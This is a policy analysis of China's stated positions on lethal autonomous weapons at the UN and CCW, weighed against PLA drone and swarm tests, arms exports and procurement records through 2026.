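China submitted a paper on regulating military AI to the CCW's review conference in December 2021. China Daily, a state newspaper, presented it as a responsible call to keep weapons under human control and to make rules that stop AI from deciding how they are used. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called it "gibberish". The paper did little to reduce the ambiguity, because a general demand for human control does not specify whether an officer must approve each strike or only be able to call it off. Bode and colleagues quote a more specific Chinese phrase from the same year, "human suspension at any time", which would allow a strike that no officer had approved, as long as one could call it off.

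The 2022 working paper made it much clearer that China supported banning only some autonomous weapons. China divided them into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The five characteristics now defined the unacceptable group. Acceptable weapons could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they were always under human control, could be suspended by people at any time, and complied with the laws of war. China also said that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defence.

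The two categories leave a gap, however. The drone without its recall link fits neither, because it distinguishes its targets and does not evolve, but nobody can suspend it. Many weapons could fall into this gap, including any that loses its radio link to jamming. China also left each country to decide its own measures for acceptable weapons. It asked states for "self-restraint" in research and development, which went beyond the 2018 position that covered only use, but it proposed no way for others to verify that restraint.

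China became more guarded about timing. Mako quotes a 2024 statement in which China supports a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and a similar one from October 2025. China means once states have agreed on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. This is similar to its 2016 view that definitions had to come first, but China had sounded readier to negotiate in its call of 13 April 2018. Since the CCW works by consensus, China can help decide whether those conditions are ever met. Mako also writes that China insists on "meaningful human control", but China called that phrase vague in 2016 and wrote only of "human control" in 2022.

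On 6 November 2025, a committee of the General Assembly adopted a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. In the vote, 156 states were in favour, the United States and Russia were against, and China abstained. China thus neither joined the open opponents nor committed to the majority's timetable, so its position remained as ambiguous as before.

Later that month, in its *Working paper* (2025) for a CCW meeting, China supported continued discussion of LAWS and called the CCW the most appropriate forum. The paper mentioned neither a ban nor a binding instrument on these weapons. This is weaker evidence than the similar omission in April 2018, because the 2025 paper covers conventional arms in general and much of it is about clearing landmines.

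The CCW's next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, puts China on the other side, with Iran and many European states, as supporting a new protocol or willing to have one.

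This is a more favourable signal than the abstention a year earlier, but China risked little by sending it, because Russia was already blocking a stronger mandate. It also leaves open what China would want a protocol to cover. A protocol limited to weapons with all five characteristics would satisfy China's stated position and still leave the drone on the road legal.

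## What weapons tests, exports and purchases show

Chinese officers' articles are mostly forecasts, and China's UN papers make promises that leave it some latitude. The weapons themselves offer a check on both, because the PLA can delegate firing decisions only to machines it has, but they are also hard to interpret. In her 2020 paper on AI weapons, Kania noted that nobody can tell from a drone's appearance how much it flies itself and how much someone steers it from the ground. She also warned that displays and press reports may be signals to foreign governments, or disinformation.

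One of Kania's examples is a 2016 remark by a senior designer at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker. He predicted that China's cruise missiles would have "a very high level of AI and autonomy". He said commanders would be able to control them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight. The remark appeared in English in China Daily, which Kania took as a sign that it was meant for Western readers. Even taken at face value, the remark describes missiles whose mode is chosen by the commander.

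The word "autonomous" also covers several tasks. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone in the Chinese air force, says it can land by itself when it meets unexpected conditions. That ability concerns flying and doesn't show whether a person or the drone releases its missiles.

### Swarms and the air force contest

In November 2016 the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together. They coordinated through a decentralised network, so the loss of one aircraft would not break up the group. In June 2017 CETC launched 119 drones from catapults, and a later Chinese test used 200. Kania described the first two flights in *Swarms at War* (Jamestown Foundation, 2017).

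Nobody can steer 119 aircraft by hand, so software must have kept them in formation. The reports mention take-offs and complex formations, but no live attack. A computer-generated sequence that circulated in the Chinese media in 2016 did show the swarm hunting down a missile launcher and dive-bombing it.

The number of drones in a test is a poor measure of how much they decide for themselves. A private company flew 1,000 at Guangzhou in early 2017, but Kania thought it unclear how sophisticated that effort was. A thousand drones can each follow a preprogrammed path, as they do in light shows. She also noticed that China seemed to be deliberately following American tests with larger ones. The United States had released 103 small drones from fighter jets in October 2016, and CETC's second flight used 119.

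But if a swarm of 60 drones reaches its targets within the same few seconds, an operator can't approve 60 separate strikes. The operator has to approve the attack once and let the drones divide the targets among themselves, or give up most of the advantage of a swarm. The PLA was funding some of the technology for this in 2016, when its Equipment Development Department invited research on "bee swarm" drones that could organise their own networks and resist jamming. Its guidelines treated target recognition in satellite and aerial images as a separate topic.

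The air force announced its 2018 swarm contest on the day China called for a ban, and 50 teams took part. It published details of a second contest in November 2019. The contests show that the air force wants swarms and is looking widely for people who can build them. But a contest entry is far from being a weapon in service, and a team can win without anyone deciding who would approve an attack in war.

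### A missile boat, armed helicopters and Esper's warning

The Look Out II, an uncrewed missile boat from the Chinese company Yunzhou Tech, is more informative because its makers specified who controls its weapons. They described the boat, which steers itself, as autonomous but said a person fires its missiles. This is only the makers' account. Human control also depends on a working radio link, which an enemy would try to jam.

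Ziyan, a Chinese drone company, marketed small armed helicopters as able to attack autonomously in swarms. In November 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were offering Middle Eastern customers drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including in targeted strikes. He didn't name a company. Kania thought he might have meant Ziyan, but added in a note that nothing beyond the company's marketing confirmed what its helicopters could do.

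Esper was right to say "advertised as", because arms companies gain by exaggerating what their weapons can do, and "autonomous attack" could mean anything from finding a target unaided to flying the last kilometre towards one that an operator picked. The advertisements are evidence about exports, not about the PLA's own practice. Even if a helicopter can attack by itself, the customer decides whether to use that mode.

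Exports deserve attention whatever the PLA does, because a foreign military might be the first to use a Chinese weapon in combat without human supervision. By Kania's count, Chinese companies had made more than 90 percent of armed drone sales up to 2020, and one of them had opened factories for its CH-4 drone in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. Some exported drones had crashed, but Kania pointed out that manufacturers could use foreign customers' experience to improve their products.

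### No fielded "AI weapon" and no published rule

In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own dictionary definition of an AI weapon, though several systems came close in function. Chinese engineers had worked for years on missiles that recognise their targets. The PLA had also reportedly converted old tanks and fighter aircraft to run by remote control or with some autonomy. It may have intended the aircraft to swamp Taiwan's air defences with cheap targets.

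The scope of Kania's finding depends on what counts as AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) mentions the ASN-301, a Chinese copy of Israel's Harpy. A Harpy loiters until it picks up a radar's signal, then dives on the radar without human approval. It is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but it can match a signal to a stored list without machine learning. Kania's finding therefore doesn't mean that every Chinese weapon needs a human to choose its target.

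She also knew of no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Chinese defence researchers sometimes rate a system by its "level of intelligence" (智能等级), which measures the machine's capabilities without specifying what a person must do. The PLA may have secret rules, but without public ones, neither outsiders nor the customers who buy its suppliers' weapons can hold it to any standard.

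Kania's larger worry was that the PLA, in its haste to overtake the United States, might deploy weapons that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable under actual operational conditions". The PLA had several bases for testing weapons but had published nothing on how it tested autonomous ones, and its lack of recent combat experience made it harder to know what the tests left out. She also noted, however, that the PLA seemed fairly pragmatic about the reliability of new technology.

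In January 2019 two Chinese researchers, one from the Academy of Military Science and one from the Rocket Force, wrote about the security risks of intelligentized war and how to control them. That September the academy held a conference on the legal problems of military AI. Kania found this encouraging, but she judged legal and ethical concerns less prominent in Chinese military writing than in American debates. The PLA also had no career track for military lawyers like the American one, so few people had the job of raising such objections during an operation.

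In 2017 Kania expected the PLA to be "likely less constrained" than the United States by legal and ethical concerns. American practice since then makes the contrast less clear. The version of Directive 3000.09 that the Pentagon issued in January 2023 permits autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for many such weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does little to constrain software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, which the US company Palantir supplies. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people would have shared the work. One strike killed about 120 children at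 a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The United States still has a public rule and a review process, and China has shown neither. But a human who formally approves every strike can be under severe time pressure in either force, and the two cannot yet be compared because the PLA has not fought a war with such software.

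### What the PLA buys

Purchases are better evidence of intentions than air shows, because an armed force that pays for something presumably wants it. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre where Kania had been a fellow, have published three large studies of procurement documents that the PLA made public.

Fedasiuk and colleagues narrowed more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 to 18,354 public contracts for equipment, then searched the titles for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned". After removing false matches, they had 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, 1.9 percent of the equipment contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used more than 9,000 requests from the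 same two years, in which the PLA described what it wanted and invited companies to bid.

| Study | Sample | Money | What the documents were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 contracts, April to November 2020 | Average of $240,000 where the price was public | 121 for vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, 15 for command, 14 for target recognition, the rest for other uses |
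| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 awards, 2023–24 | $535.5 million for the 2,090 with a stated price | Many kinds of AI goods and services; the study is about who supplied them |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests, 2023–24 | Mostly small budgets | Command, surveillance, cyber and targeting; the study leaves out most robots and vehicles |

These figures do not show how much the PLA spends on weapons that choose their own targets. The 2020 study comes closest, with 78 contracts for command, intelligence and surveillance against 14 for target recognition. But it counts contracts, not spending, and the 121 vehicle contracts may or may not be for such weapons. Fedasiuk and colleagues found it difficult to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones in the records, and Kania had a similar difficulty with photographs. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task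 because many were vague or covered several tasks.

The contracts are also too small to buy complete weapons. Awards from 2023 and 2024 with a stated price average about $256,000, enough for software, sensors or a study. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the largest AI projects were probably classified. The lack of an autonomous missile in these samples is therefore weak evidence that the PLA isn't building one.

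The documents are more useful on decision support. In the few command contracts from 2020 with enough detail to judge, the software seemed designed to help people decide rather than replace them. One contract covered a "decision-making model" for battalion and company commanders. The later requests extend decision support to almost every kind of operation. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees such software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, one of the attractions Kania had suggested in 2017.

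American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find a target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a moment, strike, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, which come before an officer decides to fire, and a few concerned the last. This supports the cautious view Kania took in 2020, though a hurried officer may simply accept the target the software proposes.

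A few requests went further. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles, and others were for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and torpedoes home in better. A missile that picks out a ship from the waves after launch makes a small targeting decision, though an officer has already decided to attack. Research on the recognition software was still immature in 2021. Fedasiuk and colleagues cited Chinese papers that reported accuracy above 80 percent. A program that misidentifies one object in six or seven is useful for alerting an analyst but dangerous if it can fire weapons.

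### Drones and swarms since 2025

China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* (2026). These machines are much more varied than Kania's examples from 2016 to 2019. But a parade, like an air show, gives no evidence about the machines' software.

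Since at least 2020, the PLA has discussed using AI to let a single command post coordinate dozens of drones, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The request for a system to control 80 aircraft fits that aim. The paper also cites a public Pentagon assessment from 2023 that China was prioritizing AI-enabled autonomy in its uncrewed systems. A human commander could still pick the targets, but would have less time for each drone as the number of drones grew.

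Evidence of weapons that take over more of the attack is newer. In the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote that the PLA was developing swarms of aerial drones that could identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks on it. Those abilities go well beyond the formation flying of 2017. They also cautioned that Chinese state media may oversell new uncrewed vehicles. Even if a swarm can coordinate an attack, that doesn't show whether a person or a machine would order it.

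CSET's summary of *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms that would fight in cities with minimal human oversight, particularly in a war over Taiwan. This is the closest match so far to the possibility Kania raised in 2017, but it is research, not a weapon in service. China told the UN in 2016 that it doubted autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, which such a swarm would have to do in crowded streets.
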